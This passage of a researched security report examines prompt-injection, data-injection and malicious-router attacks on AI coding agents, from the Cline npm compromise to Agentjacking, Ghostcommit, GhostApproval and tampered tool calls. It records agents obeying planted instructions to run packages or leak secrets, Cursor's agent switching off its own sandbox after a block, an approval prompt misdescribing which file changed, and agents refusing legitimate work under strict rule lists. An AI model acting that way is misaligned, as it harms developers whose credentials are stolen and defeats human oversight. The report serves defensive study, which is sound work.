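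Khan ran the tests in a public copy of Cline's repository. On 28 January an account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", opened an issue in the real repository. Bargury recovered the issue's title, which closely followed one of Khan's tests and contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the account's fork. The package's install script would download and run another script. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". This was 12 days before Khan's article, so the attacker can't have got the idea from the article and probably got it from the public tests. Researchers who test an unfixed flaw should use a private copy.

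The evidence for the next link is indirect. In several of the nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, the clean-up step after checkout produced no output. Khan regards this as a sign of Cacheract, which works by altering that step. He could not tell whether the intruder got in through the triage agent, but he considered it the most obvious route.

Nobody has publicly identified who published version 2.3.0. Bargury is highly confident that glthub-actions published it, and thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter because it had attacked a New Relic test repository the day before. But mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the working notes of his investigation, leaves open whether someone else had obtained the stolen token. Rizwan refers only to "a third party". Cache poisoning is the most likely explanation for the theft, but these sources don't directly connect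 the issue of 28 January to the package of 17 February.

### What the package did

Version 2.3.0 of Cline differed from the previous release only in its package description file, which had a new version number and an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline deprecated version 2.3.0. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated builds and repeat installations also count as downloads. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of Cline over the 30 days to 17 February. That averages about 4,650 every eight hours, so the version seems to have had roughly normal traffic. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that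 day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background and can reach the user's files and credentials. Plate found that the package neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service, and he rated the impact as low. Plate is probably right about what happened on users' machines, since Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up. But the impact depended on what the attacker chose to publish, and they could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' credentials.

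StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, mainly because it came from a user account rather than Cline's usual GitHub workflow. Cline took nearly eight hours to replace it. Deprecating a version only warns people who install it, and version 2.3.0 was still available for download when Plate wrote his analysis.

### The token that stayed active

When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it revoked the tokens for the two extension registries. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

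Cline had a second chance the next day, when Khan passed on the anonymous warning. The company replied on 11 February that all earlier tokens were invalid and that its audit of 41 npm versions had found no unauthorised releases. But an audit of past releases can't show whether a thief still holds a working token, and someone used one on 17 February.

Rizwan writes that Cline now checks the credential itself, by testing that the registry rejects it or by matching its fingerprint. This is the incident's most useful lesson about revocation, and it also applies to a leaked provider key. Teams need a record of which token each workflow uses so that they know which one to test.

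If a team replaces its tokens while hostile code is still in the build cache, the next release job can leak the new tokens. Cline removed caching from its publishing workflows the same day it began replacing credentials.

Expiry dates would have helped less than one might expect, because the thief waited at most three weeks before using Cline's token. GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that npm, which it owns, would revoke its older "classic" tokens, but existing tokens of the newer, more limited kind kept their expiry dates.

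### Publishing with short-lived tokens

After the incident Cline stopped using stored npm tokens and switched entirely to trusted publishing. Under this system, npm accepts a release because a particular workflow can prove its identity through OpenID Connect. The exchange works as follows on GitHub:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. The maintainer can also require a particular GitHub environment, which can have approval rules of its own.
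2. The maintainer gives the workflow permission to request identity tokens.
3. When a release job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs a short statement that names the repository and workflow, and marks it as intended for npm so that other services will reject it.
4. The npm program on the runner sends this token to the registry. The registry checks the signature and compares the details with those the maintainer registered.
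5. If they match, the registry returns a publishing token that is limited to the package and, according to npm, typically lasts an hour.
6. The program uploads the new version with that token. For a public package from a public repository, it also attaches provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built the package.

The project no longer has a permanent npm token that it could leak or forget to revoke, but this breaks only part of the Cline attack chain.

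| Link | Effect of trusted publishing | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title reaches an agent with a shell | None | Restricted tools; a check on who can start the agent |
| The triage job writes to the shared cache | None | Read-only cache access |
| The release job runs code from the cache | None | No caching in release jobs |
| That code obtains a publishing credential | Removes the stored token, but the code can still get a short-lived one | A person approves each release |
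| The thief publishes days later | Blocks it on npm, if the package no longer accepts ordinary tokens | Prompt, tested revocation |

The condition in the last row decided the outcome at Cline. Likhith and Plate both found that Cline already used trusted publishing for its legitimate releases. But the package still accepted ordinary tokens, so the thief could bypass trusted publishing. npm's *Trusted publishers* recommends a setting that requires two-factor authentication and disallows tokens. Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them* adds that this setting blocks publication with a token from a maintainer's laptop, which deleting the tokens in CI workflows would not do.

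Trusted publishing also does not stop an attacker who steals credentials while the release job is running. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a family of popular web libraries. The attacker used a pull request to run code in a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger and poisoned the cache. When the release job restored the cache, the hostile code took the identity token from the runner's memory and published directly to npm. The theft disproved the claim in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), published at the July 2025 launch, that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. These packages did steal credentials, which they used to spread to other projects.

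Missing provenance had helped to expose the Cline release, but the TanStack packages carried valid provenance because the real release workflow had produced them. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets security levels for build systems, explains that provenance records which workflow ran but can't show whether hostile code ran inside it. Both TanStack workflow runs had failed, however, so an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

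In June 2026, GitHub stopped jobs on the default branch from writing to the cache if an outsider can trigger them (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This covers jobs triggered by new issues, so Cline's triage job could not poison the cache today. Scheduled jobs keep write access, so an agent that reads the day's issues every night could still poison the cache if a malicious issue hijacked it. GitHub has since added a `cache-mode` setting that lets maintainers limit cache access for a single workflow or job. They should also follow npm's advice never to use caching in release builds.

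Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, offers stronger protection against hostile code in the release job. Maintainers can allow the workflow only to submit a version, which stays unavailable until one of them approves it with two-factor authentication. Under that setting, the TanStack attacker could have submitted packages but not released them. However, a maintainer must approve every release manually, which is a burden for a project that publishes every night, and the protection depends on the maintainer noticing that something is wrong.

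Users also gained some protection from npm 12, which turns off install scripts unless the user approves them (GitHub, 2026). This would have kept version 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw.

None of these npm measures protects Cline's editor extension, which had been installed more than five million times before the incident. Cline replaced the extension's publishing tokens and said it was looking for more secure alternatives to its remaining automation credentials.

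## False tool results and hidden images on a developer's own machine

Cline's triage agent ran on a temporary machine that held one job's credentials. On a laptop, an agent usually runs commands with the permissions of the developer who started it, so it can reach SSH keys, cloud credentials, package registry tokens and the `.env` files where many projects keep passwords and API keys. These secrets remain on the laptop after the task ends. But the developer is usually there to confirm or refuse commands.

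Attackers have already planted text on developers' machines. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without permission. The file contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, and Codex followed them in more than 90% of Forever's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Demonstrations from mid-2026 show that attackers can also use error reports, images and other people's names.

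### Forged error reports in Sentry

The Sentry service collects error reports from running software. A website sends its reports with a DSN (Data Source Name), a key that identifies the project. Anyone can find this key in the JavaScript that the website sends to browsers. Sentry documents this as safe because the key can only be used to submit reports, not read them. That was reasonable when people read the reports, but an agent may run a command that it finds in one.

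Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes the attack, which the company named "Agentjacking". The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website and submits a false error. The sender controls the error message and most of the accompanying data, so the attacker can add headings and a "Resolution" section that recommends a command. The report then stays in the project's list of errors.

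Later, a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent requests them from Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false report along with the real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the attacker's text now looks identical to Sentry's own guidance. The agent runs the recommended command, which downloads a package from npm and executes it with the developer's permissions. Tenet's test package checked which environment variables, cloud configuration files and git credentials it could reach.

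Tenet reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that more than 100 agents acted on its false errors. The 85% combines several products, so it is weak evidence of the success rate against any one of them. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose DSNs accepted false error reports, but theft also requires a developer there to have connected an agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands. These are the company's own figures, and it sells security for AI agents. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported that the attack had compromised several Fortune 500 companies, but Tenet's post describes tests and no thefts.

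According to the software company Pinggy, most of the failed attempts involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Pinggy dismisses this as a coincidence of configuration, but it is still a practical reason to leave confirmation on. It also suggests that many of the successful attacks ran without anyone seeing a confirmation prompt.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. It added a filter for one string from Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by changing the text. Sentry is right that it can't reliably separate hostile reports from genuine ones, because real error messages often contain code. Its MCP server could still mark text from unauthenticated senders. That would help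 a harness apply a rule to such text, though a model might ignore the mark.

Tenet's claim that no security control catches the attack is too strong. There is no break-in to detect, because each step uses access that someone has granted, but a sandbox or an egress allowlist could still stop the package from reading credentials or sending them out. When it presented further attacks at the DEF CON conference on 9 August, Tenet itself recommended blocking outbound connections by default and requiring human approval for commands.

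Those attacks, which Tenet called "Ghostjacking", used the same weakness in other services. Cloudflare's firewall records the text of the requests it blocks, so an attacker can send a request that will be blocked and wait for an agent to review the log. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent changed the company's domain settings so that its web traffic and email went to the attacker. The attack worked against Claude Code in nine of ten attempts on Cloudflare's recommended set-up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Datadog, a monitoring service, had a public key much like Sentry's.

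Tenet passed its false report through Seer, Sentry's AI agent, which coding agents can call through the Sentry MCP server. Seer repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and the coding agent then trusted it. An agent's summary of hostile text therefore needs as much suspicion as the original.

Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable seems to be based on the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). Those figures don't measure how many of the companies let an agent read the logs and act on them.

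### Why agents follow error messages

An experiment from October 2026 helps explain Tenet's results. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, gave agents the same hostile text in three places, without changing the task or the project. They used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's request.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
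|---|---|---|
| A debugging file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ignores a hostile sentence in a file may therefore obey it in an error message. Agents can't disregard errors, because programmers use agents largely to find and fix them. A Sentry report most resembles the log in this experiment, since the agent looks up a stored record. To return an error directly, an attacker needs more access, such as control of a colleague's server that the developer's program calls.

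Commercial products did better than the research harness but still complied in most trials. Across ten kinds of attack, Codex complied in 61.3% of trials and Claude Code in 58.7%. Both often refused when the text contained an explicit command or named a sensitive file, but several of the refused attacks worked after the researchers rewrote them as ordinary diagnostic advice. The ten attacks also included wasting the victim's computing budget and changing a project's state, so these percentages aren't rates of credential theft.

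Fu and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the agent's instructions. General warnings helped little, which agrees with Tenet's report that agents ran its command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Explicit lists of forbidden operations worked much better, but they made agents refuse legitimate work.

### Forged names and forged tool results

A careful developer might tell the agent to apply a fix only if a project maintainer has recommended it. Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) how an attacker can defeat this precaution by forging the maintainer's name.

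When an agent reads a GitHub issue, GitHub's tools return each comment's text along with its author and the author's role. GitHub fills in the author and role, so an outsider can't change them. But an outsider can write a comment whose text imitates the end of that comment and the start of a new one from a maintainer. The model may read this as two comments and take the second for the maintainer's advice, even though an ordinary program would still parse it as one.

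The imitation doesn't have to be exact. GitHub's tools can escape the punctuation in a comment, which means marking it so that software treats it as ordinary text. This prevents similar attacks on conventional programs, which follow fixed rules about where a field begins and ends. Language models don't follow such rules and often read the escaped punctuation as if it separated two fields.

Two formulas show how this differs from an ordinary injected instruction. Let I be the developer's instructions, T the trusted data (such as authors' names), U the untrusted data (such as the text of comments) and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. ≈ means the model gives almost the same output in both cases.

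- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

An injected instruction makes the model act as if the developer had given the attacker's order, while injected data leaves it following the developer's real instructions using false information. For example, when the developer asks for the maintainer's fix, the agent applies a fake one supplied by the attacker. Filters that search for hostile orders may find none, and a second model that checks whether the agent has stayed on task will detect no deviation.

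Choi and colleagues got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run an attacker's command in this way, and also to merge a malicious pull request. The pull request's description contained a fake record of a tool call, in the agent's own format, with harmless code as the result. The agent concluded that it had already read the proposed changes, so it never fetched the real ones. A review agent without permission to merge could make the same mistake and approve code it had never opened.

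The method also worked on agents that browse the web. An attacker could make Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser and Google's Antigravity click a chosen element, such as a button that buys a product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it labels page elements with random identifiers, which an attacker can't predict.

These demonstrations show that each product was vulnerable, but not how often an attack would work. In separate tests on six models, the forged structure succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts with JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% with data from web pages. Against recent defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time but injected data succeeded up to 50% of the time, so protection against malicious instructions evidently doesn't extend to false data.

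Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. Choi and colleagues judge that sandboxing, or tracking where each piece of data came from, can stop these attacks if the rules are detailed enough. Random labels help only with data in named fields, and stripping out suspicious characters makes the agent much less useful. A simpler remedy for the maintainer case is for the harness to look up a comment's author on GitHub and check the name against a list of maintainers, so the decision doesn't depend on how the model reads the text.

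### Ghostcommit and the instruction in the image

Ghostcommit is a proof of concept from the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) described it on 13 July. The researchers began with a pull request that asked in plain text for the contents of the project's `.env` file. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged the request as a severe risk before anyone could merge it.

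The researchers then divided the attack between two files. An AGENTS.md file contained what looked like a routine project convention requiring agents to derive a "build constant" from an image in the documentation folder. The image contained the real instruction. A reviewer that read only text would see a reference to an image but nothing about secrets.

The attack takes effect only after someone merges the pull request and a developer later gives an agent an unrelated task. The agent loads AGENTS.md, opens the image, reads the `.env` file and writes its contents into the source code as numbers. To a person, the numbers look like the constant that the convention requires. Once the developer publishes the code, anyone who can read it and knows the method can recover the secrets.

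This delay also gets around Anthropic's practice of restoring instruction files from the base branch, because the base branch contains the hostile file after the merge.

The ASSET researchers compared several combinations of harness and model. Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets with more than one model. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that Claude Code refused, even with the same model that had leaked them in another harness. A test of a model in one harness is therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave in another, and teams need to repeat the test when they change the harness or the model.

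NSFOCUS, a security company, concludes that the design of a tool's security boundaries matters more than the model's training. The comparison only partly supports this. It shows that the harness made a difference, but a harness also supplies standing instructions and controls how the model receives files and images. Claude Code's refusal may have come from those instructions, in which case the model still chose to refuse. A rule that blocked access to `.env` would be a stronger boundary because it would apply whatever the model chose.

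An attacker would not need such an elaborate method to get the file into many projects. ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the same researchers surveyed active repositories and found that 73% of merged pull requests had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

### What text-only review can catch

Bugbot and CodeRabbit did well against the plain-text version, so text review is useful. A reviewer that also read images might have caught Ghostcommit. Without one, a maintainer could still reasonably ask why an instruction file takes a constant from a picture.

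Reviewing a repository's files can't detect instructions stored elsewhere. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a security research programme, demonstrated this with a repository that contained no malicious code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the steps. The README gives ordinary setup instructions. A Python package is designed to fail on first use, with an error message that recommends an initialisation command. That command looks up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and runs whatever the record contains. The attacker controls the record and can use it to open a remote shell on the developer's machine.

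The agent has no obvious reason to object, because recovering from a failed setup is part of its job. A reviewer could notice that the script runs text from the network, which is suspicious in itself, but couldn't tell what that text would do. The attacker could also keep the record harmless until the review was over.

0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, including anything it fetches. This would help with scripts already on the disk. For text from the network, the harness would have to fetch it once and run that same copy. Otherwise, the attacker could change the text after the developer had looked at it. Blocking unknown destinations, or running unfamiliar projects on a machine without credentials, doesn't depend on anyone understanding the script.

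### What a confirmation prompt can catch

An approval prompt works when it shows the real action and the developer can recognise that the action is dangerous. A prompt that shows an unfamiliar package in a Sentry fix might meet both conditions. In Choi and colleagues' attacks, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all showed the true action and asked before they ran the command or merged the pull request. But the agents also gave reasons based on the forged comment or tool result, and a developer who relied on those reasons would probably approve. To find the forgery, the developer would have to check the issue or pull request on GitHub, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

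Approval prompts can also describe the action incorrectly. In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a flaw in six coding assistants (ITPro, *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*). A hostile repository contains a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The link has a harmless name but can lead to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the developer's machine.

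Cursor and Antigravity showed the developer the link's name, then wrote to the file it pointed to. Claude Code noted in its reasoning that the link led to Claude's own settings, but its prompt to the developer described the change only as an edit to "project settings.json". Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing its Accept and Reject buttons, so Reject could only undo an attack that had already happened. Amazon Q Developer also wrote the change first and then offered an undo option.

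Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. That argument is weak because the user had approved an edit to a different file than the one that changed. Claude Code has resolved such links since version 2.1.173.

A prompt that covers a whole folder gives the developer even less to judge. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that Forever Security reported in October 2026 in the web browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who clicked a link to a file in a hostile project could lose SSH keys and npm tokens from elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had first agreed to trust the project. Forever's Gal Weizman said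 that a tool is unusable on an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic did accept a report from Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

An attack on Cursor needed the user to press Enter only once. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked to run it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox that the agent can disable gives little protection once a user has mistakenly approved a command. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

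Even accurate approval prompts lose their value when there are too many. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, warns that developers get used to approving actions without reading them. Its mandatory controls limit network access, writing outside the project's folder and changing configuration files. It recommends prompting only for requests that would break such limits, and asking every time instead of saving the first answer. Developers then see fewer prompts, and each one is for an unusual request.

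### What secret scanning can catch

Secret scanners can catch a key that someone pastes into source code by mistake, but they tend to miss disguised keys, as Copilot's scanner did. Ghostcommit evaded these scanners by having the agent write the secrets as numbers.

A scanner could also try to undo common disguises, or compare new code with disguised copies of the project's known secrets. Both would catch careless attackers, but an attacker can test a new disguise against a public scanner in advance, so the defender would always be adding rules for methods that had already worked. Denying the agent access to the `.env` file stops the leak whatever the disguise.

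Scanning a repository also misses secrets that are stolen without being written to it. The package in the Sentry attack can send environment variables straight to a server, and 0DIN's remote shell lets the attacker read files directly. After an agent has run a stranger's command, a clean scan therefore doesn't show that the keys on the machine are still safe to use.

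## Third-party routers between the agent and the model provider

All the traffic between the agent and the model provider passes through the router, so its operator can attack without misleading a model or a person. The attacks on developers' machines in the last section had to mislead one or the other.

### Why people use routers and why encryption doesn't help

A router gives a team one address and one key for many providers. It can switch to another provider when one fails, spread requests over several accounts and keep the billing in one place. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial router OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that LiteLLM, a router that teams can host themselves, has over 240 million downloads from Docker Hub.

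Other people use routers because they can't buy access directly or can't afford it. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) describes a large resale market in China, where access to OpenAI and Anthropic is restricted. Thousands of anonymous sellers run open-source router software and sell credit for it, and some on the shopping site Taobao have more than 30,000 repeat purchases.

Switching an agent to a router usually means changing one address in its settings. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. Of the 25 that were interactive agents or similar programs, 23 let users enter their own key or a custom address.

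A router sits between two encrypted connections, one from the agent to the router and one from the router to the provider. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, protects both from outsiders. But the router decrypts each message before encrypting it again for the other connection, because it has to read the request to choose a provider and attach the right API key. Between those two steps, it holds the prompt, the files the agent has read and the model's tool calls as unencrypted text.

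The developer puts the router between the agent and the model provider by entering the router's address, whereas a network eavesdropper would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to gain the same access. Stricter checks on the router's certificate don't help, because they only confirm that the agent has reached the router the developer chose.

A hostile router can attack an agent without prompt injection. If the model outputs a tool call to run an installer from a project's official website, the router can replace the website's address with the attacker's and leave the rest of the call unchanged. The harness receives a valid call to a tool it supports, has no original to compare it with, and runs it.

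*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) calls this payload injection and describes two ways to make it harder to catch. The router can replace the name of a software package with a nearly identical name that the attacker has registered. The agent then installs the wrong package from the usual registry, so a list of approved websites doesn't stop it. The router can also leave traffic unchanged until a condition is met, such as a certain number of requests or a session with auto-approval on. In a separate attack, secret exfiltration, the router copies the credentials that pass through it without changing anything, and the client cannot detect the copying.

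Routers also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an analysis of the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a Taobao seller. The seller buys from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter to reach the company that runs the model. Each of these services can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the first and can't see the others.

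Even a router that isn't malicious can leak one customer's prompts to another. Providers cache recently processed prompts to save work, and they keep each organisation's cache separate. By default, OpenRouter sends many customers' requests under its own shared credentials, so the provider treats them as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) showed that an ordinary OpenRouter user could test whether someone else had sent a particular prompt, and could potentially reconstruct it. The caches were separate when customers supplied their own provider keys.

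### What 428 routers did

On 9 April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of hostile routers. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, researchers registered an account with each router they tested and connected a sandboxed agent. They gave the agent a random selection of tasks, some of their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks produce the tool calls an attacker would want to alter, such as shell commands and package installations. The researchers executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible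 attacks and confirmed attacks.

The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They also planted AWS credentials in the traffic and counted a credential as used if it later produced activity at AWS.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call into an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
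| Hid these changes behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Passed on a planted AWS credential that someone then used | 0 | 17 |
| Passed on the key to a planted Ethereum wallet that someone then emptied | 0 | 1 |

Two of the routers altered tool calls only under certain conditions. One waited for 50 requests first. The other acted only when the session seemed to be running on auto-approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A developer who tried either router with ten requests could have found nothing wrong. The researchers found nine routers that alter tool calls, but their own tests were also finite, so they may have missed others.

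One of the 28 paid routers tampered (3.6%, exact 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 18%), compared with eight of the 400 free routers (2%, interval 0.9% to 3.9%). The study therefore can't show whether paying makes a router more or less likely to tamper. No paid router stole credentials, but this is also weak evidence. If paid routers stole AWS credentials at the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no thefts about 30% of the time.

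These intervals account only for chance, and the sample wasn't random. It represents the market for cheap resold access, mostly in Chinese-language shops and communities, and most of the free routers ran one of two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api. The researchers didn't test OpenRouter, companies' own LiteLLM installations or the routing services of large cloud companies. Those services could alter traffic in the same ways, but the study doesn't estimate how often they do.

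The credential counts also don't show who stole the keys. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any service in a chain could have taken a planted key, as could an automated scanner that found it on a compromised machine further along. This makes little difference to a developer whose key was stolen, but it means that 17 is the number of routes that leaked a credential, and the number of dishonest operators could be lower.

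### A leaked key and a set of decoy routers

Liu and colleagues then studied how a router that seems honest can send its users' traffic to someone else. They first posted one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 through the key, including more than seven Codex sessions. In at least one session, the researchers could see several different credentials.

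The logs were often not enough to determine whether a router operator had added the key to its stock of keys or an unrelated person had used it directly. Either way, traffic had reached an account whose owner the users didn't know.

In the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 other IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Some of these attempts were probably routine scanning, but other router operators also began to use the decoys in their own chains of routers. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers could see 99 different credentials in the traffic.

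Auto-approval was on in 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), so most of these developers, who had the least trustworthy route to a model, had also switched off the one check that might have caught an altered command. A hostile operator in the researchers' position could have run a command on the developers' machines in those sessions by altering a single tool call, with no triggers or disguises. The figure doesn't describe Codex users in general, because people who buy the cheapest access may also be less careful about permissions.

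### How agents handle an altered tool call

Liu and colleagues built a router that carried out all their attacks to test whether agents would notice tampering. They connected it to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, and sent 1,000 requests through each for every type of attack. None of the four checked whether a response matched what the provider had sent. The altered calls arrived in a valid form in 100% of cases when the router changed commands and 99.6% when it swapped packages. These figures don't show how many calls would have run, since a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped them.

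In July 2026, Fu and colleagues used a test system called SIDEL to check whether coding agents would run malicious tool calls. They wrote 400 such calls, including thefts of private data, harmful packages and deliberately faulty code, and inserted each into three real programming tasks. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode ran all of them, even in their more restrictive automatic modes.

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but it failed in these tests because the restriction was an instruction to the model, and the altered call came from the router. Modes that ask a second model to review each action also failed, because the review request went through the same router, which could tamper with the answer. These safeguards protect against a malicious router only if the harness enforces the restriction locally or reaches the reviewer by another route.

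The researchers left out modes in which a person confirms each call, so the result doesn't show whether confirmation would stop the attack. The confirmation prompt would display the altered command, and a developer might notice that it was wrong. In some versions of the attack, though, the router also rewrote the model's explanation to fit the new command. The study used only three tasks and ran each combination once, but the small sample matters less than it would for prompt injection, because the attack doesn't depend on getting a model to follow injected instructions.

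Developers would probably not notice the attack from the agent's work. With four different models behind Claude Code, tampering lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that tampered code can still pass tests. They had a router insert a security flaw into bug fixes for Django, a web framework, with five models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A hidden security check failed in 69% of 60 cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. About half of the altered fixes passed the project's public tests, only slightly fewer than before.

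### Policy gates, anomaly screening and logs

A developer can check tool calls locally, without help from the router or the provider. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences on artificial examples they generated themselves.

| Defence | Changed commands | Swapped packages | Triggered attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
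| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Local log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks shell commands that download from websites or install packages that aren't on its approved lists. It needs a package list as well as a website list because a swapped package comes from an approved registry, so the website list alone wouldn't catch it. All the gate's false positives were downloads from legitimate mirror sites that the researchers hadn't listed.

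The gate failed every time against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker could host the malicious program on an approved website, or first plant a script on the machine and later have the agent run it with a harmless-looking command. Many approved sites, including GitHub, let anyone publish files, so most attackers can use the first method.

The results of such a gate depend heavily on the examples used to test it. In SIDEL, a similar gate stopped only 31% to 44% of malicious calls, and 30% to 44% of the calls it blocked were benign. Many of the 400 attacks named no website or package, and almost a third created or edited a file, for instance to add faulty code. The perfect score in the first test therefore applies only to suspicious downloads and installations, which are just some of the actions a router can request from an agent.

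Anomaly screening looks for unusual features in a tool call, such as risky shell patterns or random-looking text. A false positive rate of 6.7% is high for an agent that may make hundreds of calls, because it would mean about 20 false alarms in a session with 300 harmless calls. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

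SIDEL got somewhat better results by having a separate model, connected directly to a provider, review each call. The four reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of malicious calls, depending on the model and how well the router had disguised the change. But a team that can connect its reviewer directly could often connect its agent directly too, which would remove the problem.

A local log helps a team work out afterwards which sessions and secrets a bad router could have seen, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 KB. The log has to leave out the secrets themselves, since an attacker could otherwise steal them from it.

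In Claude Code, a developer can build a policy gate with a hook, a program that the harness runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that this gate can fail silently. If the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues as if there were no hook, and if auto-approval is on, the call runs. A mistyped path in the settings also disables the gate. The developer should write the hook to refuse anything it can't interpret, and check that it runs.

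### Responses signed by the provider

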